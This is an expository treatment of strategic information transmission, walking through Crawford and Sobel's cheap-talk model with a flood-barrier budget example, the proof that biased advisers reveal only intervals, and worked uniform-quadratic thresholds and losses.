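# Cheap talk and threshold equilibria in strategic information transmission, and how they change under bounded rationality

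## The sender-receiver game and the ideas it rests on

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that studies advice when one person has information, another must act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. Suppose a government minister must set the budget for a flood barrier and wants to spend exactly what it needs, but does not know the figure. An adviser has read the engineering reports and knows it. The adviser also wants the barrier to work but always prefers a somewhat larger budget than the minister does, perhaps because the adviser's own department will run the project. The adviser can say anything for free, the words commit nobody, and the minister cannot check them before spending the money. How much can the minister learn from the adviser?

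Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The name can mislead, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*. The adviser's words do not directly affect anyone's payoff, but the minister acts on them, and the resulting budget matters to both people. A misinformed minister makes a poor decision, which also hurts the adviser if the two want nearly the same thing.

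Most later work starts from the model of Crawford and Sobel (1982), who showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey independently studied a similar game in a discussion paper, Green and Stokey (1980), *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission*, which was not published in a journal until 2007. They considered an organisation in which one person gathers information and another decides, and the two may have different preferences over outcomes and different prior beliefs. They conclude in the 2007 version that giving the first person better information does not always leave the two better off.

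### The order of play

Chance moves first and draws the state, which only the adviser will learn. Here the state is the right budget, a number t between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the largest possible budget, say 100 million. Before the draw, both players hold the same belief, called the prior, about how likely each value is. The adviser, who is the sender, observes t and chooses a message m. The minister, who is the receiver, hears m but does not observe t, and chooses an action a, the budget. The game then ends, with no second conversation, no audit, and no reputation for the adviser to protect.

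In the standard example, each player loses the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one that player wanted. The minister's payoff is −(a − t)² and the adviser's is −(a − t − b)², where the bias b is the difference between their preferred budgets in the same state. With b equal to 0.05, the adviser wants 45 million when the barrier needs 40, and 85 million when it needs 80. Both players know b. The message m appears in neither formula, so it is cheap talk. With squared losses, the minister's best choice under uncertainty is the average of the possible needs, weighted by probability.

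Crawford and Sobel allowed payoffs more general than squared losses. As Sobel (2007) summarizes in *Signaling Games*, they assumed that payoffs are smooth, that each player has a single best action in each state, that this action rises with the state, and that the sender's best action is always higher than the receiver's.

### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player could face. The adviser's strategy specifies a message for each possible need, or the probabilities of sending each of several messages. The minister's strategy specifies a budget for each possible message.

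A belief is the set of probabilities that the minister attaches to the possible needs after hearing a message. If the minister knows the adviser's strategy, Bayes' rule gives the right belief. The probability of a need is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability that the adviser sends this message when that is the need, and divided by the overall probability of hearing the message. For example, suppose the barrier needs either 30 or 60 million, with even odds. The adviser always says "sixty" when the need is 60, and says it one time in three when the need is 30. In six typical cases, the need is 60 in three, and the adviser says "sixty" in all three. The need is 30 in the other three, and the adviser says "sixty" in one. The minister therefore hears "sixty" in four cases, and the need is 60 in three of them. The right belief after hearing "sixty" is a 3/4 probability that the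 need is 60, and the best budget is 52.5 million.

The equilibrium conditions determine whether the adviser would want to behave like that. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs for the minister. Wolitzky (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 4* on cheap talk, states three conditions that these must meet. In every state, the adviser sends a message that leads to the adviser's preferred budget among those that the available messages would lead to. After every message, the minister chooses the best budget given the minister's beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the adviser's strategy by Bayes' rule for every message that the adviser ever sends. If the adviser never sends a message, applying the rule to it would mean dividing by zero, so the definition lets the minister believe anything after it. This freedom matters little in cheap talk, because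 the minister can treat an unused message as if it were one that the adviser does send.

Words have no fixed meaning in the model, and their literal meaning matters only when some player takes them literally. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, to a firm that understands the code. This is as good an equilibrium as one in plain English. Similarly, "sixty" means whatever the adviser's strategy makes it mean, so a report of sixty when the need is 55 doesn't deceive a minister who knows that strategy.

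### Signalling, disclosure and persuasion

Cheap talk has several close relatives, and they give quite different answers about how much the minister learns.

In costly signalling, sending a message directly lowers the sender's payoff. Sobel's survey uses Michael Spence's account of schooling, in which employers cannot see talent but can see a degree, which is harder for less able people to get. The adviser's request for a large budget would be a costly signal if it meant giving up some of the department's own funds, and if that sacrifice hurt less when the need was real.

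In verifiable disclosure, the adviser can withhold the engineering report but cannot forge it. An adviser who simply wants as much money as possible will show the report if it is the most alarming one possible. The minister then infers from silence that the need is smaller, so an adviser with the next most alarming report shows it too, and the same reasoning applies down to the least alarming report.

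In persuasion, the adviser commits to a reporting rule before learning the state, for instance by commissioning a study on public terms that send its findings to the minister whatever they are. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, distinguishes this from cheap talk by the temptation to lie. In cheap talk, the adviser chooses a message after learning the state, so an equilibrium must give the adviser no reason to send a different message in any state. Persuasion doesn't have this requirement because the adviser is already bound by the reporting rule.

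Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion into one framework by varying whether messages are verifiable and how far the sender can commit. In cheap talk, messages are unverifiable and the sender cannot commit. Fréchette and coauthors predict that more commitment has opposite effects on how much information the sender conveys, depending on whether messages are verifiable.

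The minister cannot commit either. If the minister could make a binding promise to approve any request up to 70 million, whatever the request revealed, that would be delegation. Wolitzky notes that delegation allows more outcomes than cheap talk.

### Why babbling is always possible

Suppose the minister ignores the adviser and spends whatever is best on the prior alone, which is 50 million if every need from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The adviser's words then have no effect, so the adviser loses nothing by choosing them without regard to the need. Words chosen that way contain no information, so the minister is right to ignore them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is called the babbling equilibrium, and it exists whatever the adviser's bias, even when adviser and minister want exactly the same thing.

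Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie and both people speak the same language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of a sentence, not from the assumption that it is noise, and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This seems right as a description of people, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require it and also allows a listener who treats every message as noise.

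### Why the adviser cannot simply tell the truth

At the other extreme, suppose the minister believes every figure. When the barrier needs 40 million, an honest adviser gets 40, which is 5 short of the preferred budget, while an adviser who says "forty-five" gets 45. The adviser will therefore add 5 to the truth, and a minister who expects this will subtract 5. Then the adviser adds 10. Farrell and Rabin show more generally that if the listener discounts every claim by some amount c, the speaker claims t + b + c and still induces the desired belief.

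Using a different code for the messages does not help. If the messages let the minister work out the exact need, then some message leads the minister to spend 45 million, and an adviser who sees a need of 40 million will send it. So when the state can take any value on a scale, no equilibrium reveals everything if the bias is positive, however small.

The continuous scale matters because an adviser with a small bias can be honest when the possible states are far enough apart. Wolitzky works through a case with only four states, which in budget terms are needs of 0, 25, 50 and 75 million, and a bias of 18.75 million. If the minister believes the adviser and the need is 0, honesty leaves the adviser 18.75 million short, while claiming 25 million overshoots by only 6.25 million, so the adviser lies. With a bias of 5 million, honesty leaves the adviser 5 million short and the smallest available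 lie overshoots by 20 million, so the adviser tells the truth. The same holds for any bias up to half the distance between neighbouring states. If the possible needs come in steps of 1 million instead of 25 million, a bias of 5 million is enough to break honesty again, because the adviser can overstate the need by exactly 5 million.

Talk can convey information on a continuous scale because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a meaningful message need not be precise. If the minister only ever reaches one of a few conclusions, the available exaggerations may all be too big to tempt the adviser, whose messages then convey some information. This is how the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's result arise.

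### Why some common interest is needed

The minister can learn something useful from the adviser's message only if the adviser wants different budgets in different states. Sobel's survey gives a short proof. Suppose the adviser wants as much money as possible, whatever the barrier needs, and one message brings a budget of 30 million while another brings 70 million. The adviser then sends the second message in every state. Only one budget can therefore occur in equilibrium, and the minister learns nothing useful from the message. In Spence's job market, every worker likewise wants the higher wage, so employers look at degrees and not at what workers say about themselves.

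By contrast, when choosing between 30 and 70 million, the adviser with a fixed bias prefers 30 if the barrier needs 20 and 70 if it needs 80. Because the choice depends on how much the barrier needs, it can convey some information about that amount.

Sobel's argument relies on a strict ranking of the actions. In an example of Wolitzky's, a seller has two goods, earns the same from selling either, and knows what each is worth to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale in every state but has no reason to lie about which good is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller and buyer still share an interest, because both prefer that the buyer, if buying at all, pick the better good.

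When the sender's and receiver's interests are fully opposed, no information is transmitted. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains that if a message were informative, the receiver would use it to do better, the sender would do correspondingly worse, and the sender would therefore prefer to have sent an uninformative one. When their interests are identical, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. Thomas Schelling had already drawn this contrast in 1960, and Wolitzky writes that Crawford and Sobel set out to understand the cases in between.

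### What "fully rational" covers

The equilibrium predictions rest on demanding assumptions about the two players. Each has correct beliefs about the other's strategy, so the minister knows exactly how the adviser turns needs into words, and the adviser knows which budget will follow each word. The minister applies Bayes' rule without error over a continuum of possible needs, not just the two in the example above. Both players have perfect memory, which matters little in a single exchange but much more when evidence arrives piece by piece or the adviser has to keep a story consistent. Both maximise exactly, taking the best option even when the next best is almost as good. Finally, all four facts are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

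Crawford regards correct beliefs as a far stronger assumption than the rationality of each player's own choices. A minister can calculate very well and still be wrong about how this adviser talks. If the game is played only once, nothing in its rules would correct the mistake.

Together, the assumptions rule out successful deception, at least on average. The minister correctly judges how often each need lies behind a given message, so the adviser gains nothing from exaggeration the minister expects. Crawford counts this against the theory, because people do deceive one another successfully. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theorists say they should, but they still assume a speaker who tells the truth only when it is in the speaker's interest.

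Later sections relax these assumptions one at a time. They cover receivers who believe what they hear, players who reason only a step or two about what the other will do, receivers who misjudge how messages depend on the facts, receivers who can store only a few distinct impressions, and senders who lose track of their own lies.

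## Why a biased sender reveals only an interval

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of the game between a biased adviser and the minister, the minister learns only which of a finite number of intervals contains the need.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, work through a case that fits the flood barrier, with squared losses, a bias of 5 million, and every need from 0 to 100 million equally likely. The most informative equilibrium is the one with the most intervals, which here is three. The adviser reports whether the need is below 13.3 million, between 13.3 and 46.7 million, or above 46.7 million, and the minister spends 6.7, 30 or 73.3 million. Readers can use these numbers to check each step of the general proof.

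### What the model assumes

When the minister spends a and the barrier needs t, the adviser's payoff is u(a, t) and the minister's is v(a, t). Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) restate the assumptions in full in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. The state t is a single number between 0 and 1, and its prior distribution has a density, so no particular value has positive probability. Both payoffs are smooth (twice continuously differentiable), and the proof needs three further restrictions on them.

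Payoffs are strictly concave in the action. For a given need, each further million adds less to a player's payoff than the one before, and eventually further millions reduce it. Each player therefore has exactly one ideal budget for each need, r(t) for the minister and s(t) for the adviser. The minister also has exactly one best budget for any belief about the need, and so never randomises.

Each payoff has a positive cross-derivative in the state (the barrier's need) and the action (the budget), so an extra million is worth more when the barrier needs more. The adviser's gain from having a larger budget instead of a smaller one therefore rises with the need. If the adviser is indifferent between the two at some need, they prefer the smaller budget at every lower need and the larger budget at every higher need. Economists call this property single crossing, because the preference between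 two budgets switches at most once as the need rises.

Finally, the two ideal budgets never coincide. Both change continuously with the need, so the same one is always higher, and here it is the adviser's. The gap s(t) − r(t) may vary with the need, but its smallest value, ε, is greater than zero. In the standard example the gap is always b, so ε is 5 million.

### Two possible budgets cannot be close together

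In any equilibrium where the minister sometimes spends a and sometimes a larger amount a′, there is some need at which the adviser sends a message that leads to a, and another at which the adviser sends a message that leads to a′. The adviser's preference between the two budgets changes continuously with the need, so the adviser is indifferent between them at some need t*.

An adviser who is indifferent between two budgets a < a′ must have an ideal budget s(t*) strictly between them, because the adviser's payoff has a single peak.

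The minister's ideal at t* lies between them as well. By single crossing, the adviser never chooses a when the need is above t*. A minister who hears a message that leads to a can conclude that the need is at most t*, and therefore spends no more than r(t*). Similarly, a message that leads to a′ implies a need of at least t*, and the minister then spends at least r(t*). Putting these together gives

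a ≤ r(t*) < s(t*) < a′.

Since s(t*) and r(t*) are at least ε apart, a and a′ are more than ε apart. The adviser therefore cannot exaggerate by a small amount.

The minister always spends between 0 and 100 million, and only finitely many budgets fit in that range if each is more than ε from the next. With a bias of 5 million, at most 20 budgets fit. The actual maximum is three, but the proof requires only a finite bound.

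If the adviser's ideal budget were above the minister's at some levels of need and below it at others, the gap would shrink to zero somewhere and the bound on the number of different budgets would disappear. Gordon and colleagues note that some games of this kind have equilibria with any number of different budgets.

### Each budget corresponds to an interval of needs

By single crossing, the adviser prefers a given equilibrium budget to a larger one only when the need is below some point, and prefers it to a smaller one only when the need is above some point. The needs at which the adviser chooses that budget therefore form an interval, and higher intervals go with larger budgets.

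Suppose the adviser instead said "unusual" for needs below 10 million or above 60 million, and "ordinary" for everything in between. If all needs are equally likely, the minister would spend 65 million after "unusual" and 35 million after "ordinary". But an adviser who sees a need of 5 million wants 10 million, which is much closer to 35 than to 65, and so would break the code by saying "ordinary".

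Words have no fixed meaning in the model, so an equilibrium determines the intervals but not which words the sender uses for them. Theorists therefore treat equilibria with the same intervals and budgets as one equilibrium, which they call an interval equilibrium or a partition equilibrium.

### The adviser is indifferent at each threshold

The state on the border between two neighbouring intervals is a threshold. Number the thresholds t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ₋₁ for an equilibrium with n intervals, and set t₀ = 0 and tₙ = 1 for the ends of the scale. Let A(x, y) be the minister's best budget on learning only that the need is between x and y. The thresholds must satisfy

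u(A(tₖ₋₁, tₖ), tₖ) = u(A(tₖ, tₖ₊₁), tₖ)  for k = 1, …, n − 1.

An adviser whose need is exactly at a threshold gets the same payoff from the budgets for the intervals below and above it. If that adviser strictly preferred the lower budget, an adviser with a slightly greater need would too, and would send the message for the interval below. With squared losses, indifference means that the adviser's ideal budget is halfway between the two. At the threshold of 46.7 million, for example, the adviser wants 51.7 million, which is 21.7 million away from both 30 million and 73.3 million.

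Indifference at each threshold is also sufficient, because single crossing then ensures that no adviser inside an interval wants to send a different message. As Wolitzky points out, this replaces infinitely many requirements, one for each need, with indifference at n − 1 thresholds and the minister's choice of the best budget for each interval.

The indifference condition is a difference equation that gives each threshold in terms of the two before it. We can look for an equilibrium by guessing t₁ and calculating the rest. If the first threshold is 10 million, the minister spends 5 million on the lowest interval. The adviser at the threshold wants 15 million, so the next budget must be 25 million, the midpoint of an interval from 10 to 40 million. At 40 million, the adviser wants 45 million, so the next budget must be 65 million, and the next interval runs to 90 million. At 90 million, the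 following budget would have to be 125 million, which is more than any possible need, so no equilibrium has its first threshold at 10 million. Starting from 13⅓ million, the next thresholds are 46⅔ and 100 million, which gives an equilibrium with three intervals. Starting from 40 million, the next threshold is 100 million, so there is also an equilibrium with two intervals, in which the minister spends 20 or 70 million.

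### Every number of intervals up to the maximum

The last part of the theorem states that if the largest possible number of intervals is N, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from 1 to N. The babbling equilibrium covers the case of one interval. For the rest, it is enough to show that if there is an equilibrium with n intervals, there is also one with n − 1.

The published proof of this part contained an error that went uncorrected for almost forty years. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, show that the theorem is correct, and they give a counterexample to the original reasoning and a corrected proof. Wolitzky locates the error in the step from n intervals to n − 1. That step needs care because, under the general assumptions, raising the first threshold can lower a later one, so it is not obvious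 that the number of intervals passes through every value as the first threshold varies.

The step also follows from letting the two players take turns adjusting to each other, a method that Gordon and colleagues use for a different purpose. This method works because the minister's best budget for an interval falls when the ends of the interval move down, and the need at which the adviser is indifferent between two neighbouring budgets falls when both budgets fall.

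Deleting the lowest threshold from an equilibrium with n intervals merges the two lowest intervals. The minister's budget for the merged interval is smaller than the old budget for its upper part, because the merged interval also includes smaller needs. The adviser at t₂ used to be indifferent between the budgets for the intervals on either side of t₂. The lower budget is now further below that adviser's ideal, so the adviser prefers the higher one and the threshold moves down. This lowers the minister's budgets, which moves the thresholds down again, and so on.

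Deleting the highest threshold of the original equilibrium instead raises the budget for the top interval. The adviser at the threshold below it then prefers the lower budget, and by the same reasoning as before, the thresholds can only move up. This second set of thresholds starts below the first and stays below it, because lower thresholds in one round lead to lower thresholds in the next. The first set keeps falling but can't fall below the second, so it converges to a point where neither player has any reason to adjust. No interval can shrink to a single need, because the minister would then spend exactly the right amount for that need, the adviser there would strictly prefer this to the smaller budget below, and the lower threshold would still be moving. The result is an equilibrium with n − 1 intervals.

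In the three-interval equilibrium for the flood barrier, for example, deleting the threshold at 13.3 million leaves only the one at 46.7. The minister then spends 23.3 or 73.3 million, and the adviser is indifferent between these budgets at 43.3 million, which becomes the new threshold. In the following rounds it falls to 41.7 and 40.8, approaching 40, the threshold of the two-interval equilibrium. Deleting the threshold at 46.7 instead makes the one at 13.3 rise to 26.7, 33.3 and 36.7, also approaching 40.

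### What condition (M) adds

The theorem allows several equilibria with the same number of intervals. Crawford and Sobel ruled this out with an extra assumption called the monotonicity condition, or condition (M). Gordon and colleagues call it the regularity condition. It holds if, for any two sequences of thresholds that start at the same t₀ and satisfy the indifference condition, the one with the higher t₁ also has the higher t₂, t₃ and so on. The sequences need not end at 1.

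It follows that there is at most one equilibrium with n intervals. If there were two, one would have a higher first threshold and therefore, by (M), a higher tₙ, but tₙ must be 1 in both.

Condition (M) also makes it possible to rank the equilibria, because both players' expected payoffs before the adviser learns the need rise with the number of intervals. With squared losses, the minister spends the average need for each message, so the minister's expected loss is the variance that remains after hearing it. The adviser's expected loss is the same variance plus b², which no message can change. Both players therefore want the remaining variance to be as small as possible, and Wolitzky notes that their interests agree here for any bias.

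The agreement can break down after the adviser learns the need. When the need is 45 million, the adviser's ideal is 50 million, which is what the minister spends if they babble. In the three-interval equilibrium, the minister spends only 30 million. Chen and colleagues show that whenever there are several equilibrium outcomes, one type of adviser gets the ideal action from babbling. They therefore do not consider the ranking a compelling reason to expect the equilibrium with the most intervals. A later section discusses which equilibrium people play.

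The usual name, "most informative equilibrium", is also open to objection, because a minister in the three-interval equilibrium doesn't know everything that a minister in the two-interval equilibrium knows. If the need is 45 million, the first minister learns that it is between 13.3 and 46.7 million, and the second learns that it is above 40 million. Equilibria with more intervals lead to better decisions on average, but their intervals usually don't subdivide those of an equilibrium with fewer.

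Finally, Crawford and Sobel showed, under their further assumptions, that closer interests allow more communication, in the sense that the minister's expected payoff in the equilibrium with the most intervals rises as the two players' preferences become more similar.

### Which priors guarantee uniqueness

Condition (M) is a statement about solutions to an equation, so it's hard to tell from the payoffs and the prior whether it holds. Crawford and Sobel gave sufficient conditions, but one of them restricts the receiver's payoff and the prior jointly. The standard example, which has a uniform prior and payoffs that depend only on the difference between the action and the state, satisfies this restriction. With payoffs of that form, no other prior does.

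Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, replaces this with separate conditions on payoffs and prior. The prior density must be log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. The uniform density is log-concave, as are the normal, logistic, extreme-value and chi-square densities when cut off to fit the scale. The payoff conditions restrict the sum of a payoff's derivatives with respect to the action and the state. As the budget rises, this sum must not fall for the adviser and must not rise for the minister. These conditions imply that when the need increases by 1 million, the minister's ideal budget increases by at most 1 million and the adviser's by at least 1 million. Squared losses with a constant bias satisfy both payoff conditions because the sum is always zero.

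Under these conditions there is at most one equilibrium for each number of intervals, because when an interval shifts up, the minister's best budget rises by no more than the shift. Suppose the interval containing the need moves from 20–30 million to 50–60 million. With a uniform prior, the best budget rises by exactly 30 million. With any other log-concave prior, it rises by 30 million or less, because the lower end of the interval gains weight relative to the upper end as the interval moves up. Szalay proves that this limit on the budget's rise holds for all intervals only if the density is log-concave.

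An equilibrium with three intervals shows how uniqueness follows. The indifference condition at t₁ determines t₁ given t₂, and the condition at t₂ determines t₂ given t₁. Szalay shows that when one threshold moves, the other moves in the same direction but by less. In the flood barrier example, it moves by half as much. If two equilibria had first thresholds 4 million apart, their second thresholds would have to be 2 million apart, and their first thresholds would then have to be 1 million apart, a contradiction. The differences shrink in the same way with any number of intervals.

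Some payoffs and priors satisfy only the older conditions, so Szalay's don't make them redundant. The advantage of Szalay's conditions is that one can change the prior within the log-concave class without creating extra equilibria, which Szalay uses to compare priors. If the minister and the adviser both come to think high needs relatively more likely (formally, if the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the need), every threshold and every budget rises in the equilibrium with a given number of intervals.

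### Where the players' rationality enters

The adviser's reasoning alone is enough to produce intervals, even if the minister makes no sensible inference from the messages. Suppose the minister answers three messages with arbitrary budgets of 10, 20 and 90 million, and the adviser knows this. An adviser with a bias of 5 million is indifferent between budgets of 10 and 20 million when the need is 10 million, and between 20 and 90 million when the need is 50 million. The adviser therefore sends the first message for needs below 10 million, the second for needs between 10 and 50 million, and the third for needs above 50 million.

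The minister's inference limits the number of intervals. The proof that budgets must be far apart assumes that a minister who hears the message leading to a concludes that the need is at most t*, and acts on it. To do this, the minister must know the adviser's strategy and apply Bayes' rule to it. A minister who believed every figure would make every budget available, so two budgets could be arbitrarily close. Mistakes in the inference can also move the thresholds without removing them. If the minister infers too little from a message, the budgets chosen will differ from the A(x, y) in the indifference condition, and an adviser who anticipates this will switch messages at different needs.

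The adviser also has to predict the minister's budgets correctly, because the indifference condition uses the payoffs from the budgets that will actually follow each message. An adviser who expects the wrong budgets still divides the needs into intervals, but sets the thresholds at points where the actual budgets would not leave the adviser indifferent.

The assumption that the adviser maximises exactly matters most near the thresholds. When the need is 45 million and the adviser's ideal budget is 50 million, the correct message leads to a budget 20 million too small, and the wrong one to a budget 23.3 million too large. An adviser who overlooks small differences could easily send the wrong message here, but would be unlikely to do so at a need of 90 million, where the choice is between a budget 21.7 million too small and one 65 million too small.

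An equilibrium requires all of this at once, because each player's strategy must be the best reply to the other's. In the example with one threshold, players who start from 46.7 million and adjust only twice stop at 41.7 million, where the minister's budgets no longer match the needs the adviser is reporting. The theorem assumes that the players are already at 40 million and does not show how they got there. It also assumes that the minister can distinguish as many messages as there are intervals.

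## Thresholds, interval counts and losses in the standard example

Economists call the standard example the uniform-quadratic case because it has a uniform prior and squared losses. A minister who knows only that the need lies in some interval spends the midpoint of that interval, and the adviser prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to t + b. These two facts are enough to calculate every equilibrium exactly.

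### Why each interval is 4b longer than the one below

Take a need that lies exactly on a threshold. The budget for the interval below falls short of this need by half the length of that interval, and the budget for the interval above exceeds it by half the length of that one. The adviser wants b more than the need. The lower budget is therefore half the lower interval plus b away from the adviser's ideal, and the higher budget is half the upper interval minus b away. The adviser is indifferent only if the two distances are equal, so half the upper interval must be 2b longer than half the lower one. The whole upper interval is then 4b longer:

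tₖ₊₁ − tₖ = (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) + 4b.

With a bias of 5 million, each interval is 20 million longer than the one below it.

If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and all n of them must add up to 1. The additions alone come to 4b(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), which equals 2n(n − 1)b, so

ℓ = 1/n − 2(n − 1)b.

Adding up the first k lengths gives the thresholds:

tₖ = k/n − 2bk(n − k).

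Without a bias, the thresholds would be evenly spaced at k/n. The bias lowers all of them, and the middle ones most, because k(n − k) is largest there.

The lowest interval must have a positive length, so an equilibrium with n intervals exists only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1.

A given number of intervals is possible only if the bias is small enough that the additions don't use up the whole scale. Jain and Roy (2026) calculate in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) solve the inequality for the number of intervals in *Truthful AI Advisors*. In an equivalent form, the maximum N is the largest whole number below ½ + ½√(1 + 2/b). For small biases this is close to 1/√(2b), so doubling the number of intervals requires a bias about a quarter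 as large.

### The minister's expected loss

When the need is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length ℓ, a minister who spends the midpoint has an expected squared error of ℓ²/12. The need falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. Summing over all n intervals gives

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the minister would lose with n intervals of equal length. The second is the extra loss from the unequal lengths that the bias causes. Each interval's contribution to the loss grows with the cube of its length, so lengthening some intervals adds more to the loss than shortening others removes.

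Raising n reduces the first term and increases the second. Jain and Roy show that the first effect is larger whenever the equilibrium with more intervals exists.

### A bias of 0.05

Suppose the adviser wants 5 million more than the minister. Four intervals are impossible, because the second, third and fourth would have to be 20, 40 and 60 million longer than the first, and these additions total 120 million on a scale of 100. With three intervals, the additions are 20 and 40 million, which leaves 40 million to divide equally among the three. The lengths are therefore 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3 million. The thresholds, about 0.133 and 0.467, and the actions, about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733, match those found earlier by guessing t₁.

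An adviser who sees a need of 13.3 million wants 18.3 million. Budgets of 6.7 million and 30 million are both 11.7 million away from that, so the adviser is indifferent between them. If the need is 12 million, the adviser wants 17 million and prefers the lower budget because it is 10.3 million away and the higher one is 13 million away. If the need is 15 million, the adviser wants 20 million and prefers the higher budget.

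With three intervals, the formula gives an expected loss of 1/108 + 0.0025 × 8/3, or about 0.0159. The loss would be 0.0233 with two intervals and 1/12, or 0.0833, with no communication. The square root of the loss gives the typical size of the minister's error, which is 12.6 million with three intervals and 28.9 million with no communication. The adviser's three messages eliminate about four fifths of the loss, even though the adviser never names a figure. The top interval contains just over half of the possible needs and accounts for 79 percent of the remaining loss.

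### A bias of 0.3

Now suppose the adviser wants 30 million more than the minister. A minister who ignored the adviser would spend 50 million. Two intervals are possible only if an adviser who sees a very low need is willing to report it. But an adviser who knows that the barrier needs nothing still wants 30 million, which is closer to 50 million than to zero. The adviser will therefore not admit even the lowest need, and a larger budget is even more attractive at higher needs, so only the babbling equilibrium remains.

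An adviser with a bias of exactly 25 million who sees a need of zero is indifferent between 0 and 50 million, so communication ends at b = 1/4.

With a bias b of 0.3, the minister's expected loss is 0.0833, the same as with no adviser. The adviser's expected loss is higher by b² in every equilibrium, so here it is 0.0833 + 0.09, or 0.1733.

### Other biases

The table gives the equilibrium with the most intervals for each of several biases. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses b = 0.1 as its example.

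| Bias b | Most intervals | Thresholds | Receiver's actions | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.011, 0.054, 0.137, 0.260, 0.423, 0.626, 0.869 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
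| 0.1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.150, 0.650 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.125, 0.625 | 0.0365 | 0.0521 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.050, 0.550 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| 1/4 | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |
| 0.3 | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.1733 |

The lowest interval is only 1 million wide when the bias is 0.04 and 1.3 million wide when it is 0.08, because both biases are just below a cut-off. As the bias approaches the cut-off, the lowest interval shrinks to nothing, so the minister's loss doesn't jump when that interval disappears. At b = 1/12, for instance, the formula gives a loss of 0.0278 for both two and three intervals.

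The rate at which the minister's loss rises with bias drops abruptly at each threshold. Just before the number of intervals falls from three to two, a small increase in bias adds 8/3 times as much to the loss as it does just after, because it makes more intervals unequal. Once babbling is the only equilibrium, more bias adds nothing to the loss.

Jain and Roy use this shape to ask how a decision maker should handle news that changes an adviser's bias. In their example, a regional manager always wants to build more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap is larger when demand is strong. The bias is 0.0249 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong. A study that reveals demand exactly allows five intervals after weak news and only babbling after strong news. Headquarters does better by commissioning a vaguer study with two possible reports. After one report, the manager's expected bias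 is 0.027, which allows four intervals, and after the other it is 0.146, which allows two. The less accurate demand forecast adds about 0.0006 to headquarters' loss, but the better advice reduces it by about 0.0022. The gain depends on the two sides playing the equilibrium with the most intervals after each report. If they babble, the vaguer study only makes the forecast worse.

### Why high messages are vaguer than low ones

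In every equilibrium in the table with more than one interval, the adviser is most precise about low needs and least precise about high ones. With a bias of 0.01, the lowest message narrows the need to a range of 2.3 million, and the highest to a range of 26.3 million.

Three equal intervals would not be an equilibrium, because an adviser who wants a larger budget would sometimes send the message above the correct one. With equal intervals, the minister would spend 16.7, 50 or 83.3 million. If the adviser's bias is 5 million, an adviser who sees a need of 30 million should send the lowest message but wants 35 million, which is closer to 50 than to 16.7. Every adviser who sees a need between 28.3 and 33.3 million would exaggerate for the same reason, and those who see a need between 61.7 and 66.7 million would send the highest message instead of the middle one.

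The higher budget has to be so large that an adviser just below the threshold doesn't want it. The minister will spend that much only if the message covers needs well above the threshold, so the interval has to be long. An adviser with a high need doesn't want a small budget, so the minister can believe a low message even when it is quite precise. If the adviser wanted a smaller budget than the minister did, the low messages would be the vague ones instead.

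### Who pays for the bias

In equilibrium, a biased adviser doesn't get a larger budget on average. The minister responds to each message by spending the average need in the cases where the adviser sends it, so the average budget equals the average need, 50 million, however large the bias is. The bias makes the budgets less accurate, which both players dislike equally.

The adviser's loss is larger than the minister's by b² because the budget is, on average, b below what the adviser wants. The formula implies that for small biases the minister's loss, which the adviser shares, is close to b/3, so b² is by far the smaller part of the adviser's loss. When b is 0.01, the shared loss is 0.0033 and b² is only 0.0001. Even this small disagreement prevents precise communication, and the resulting loss to each player is about 33 times b².

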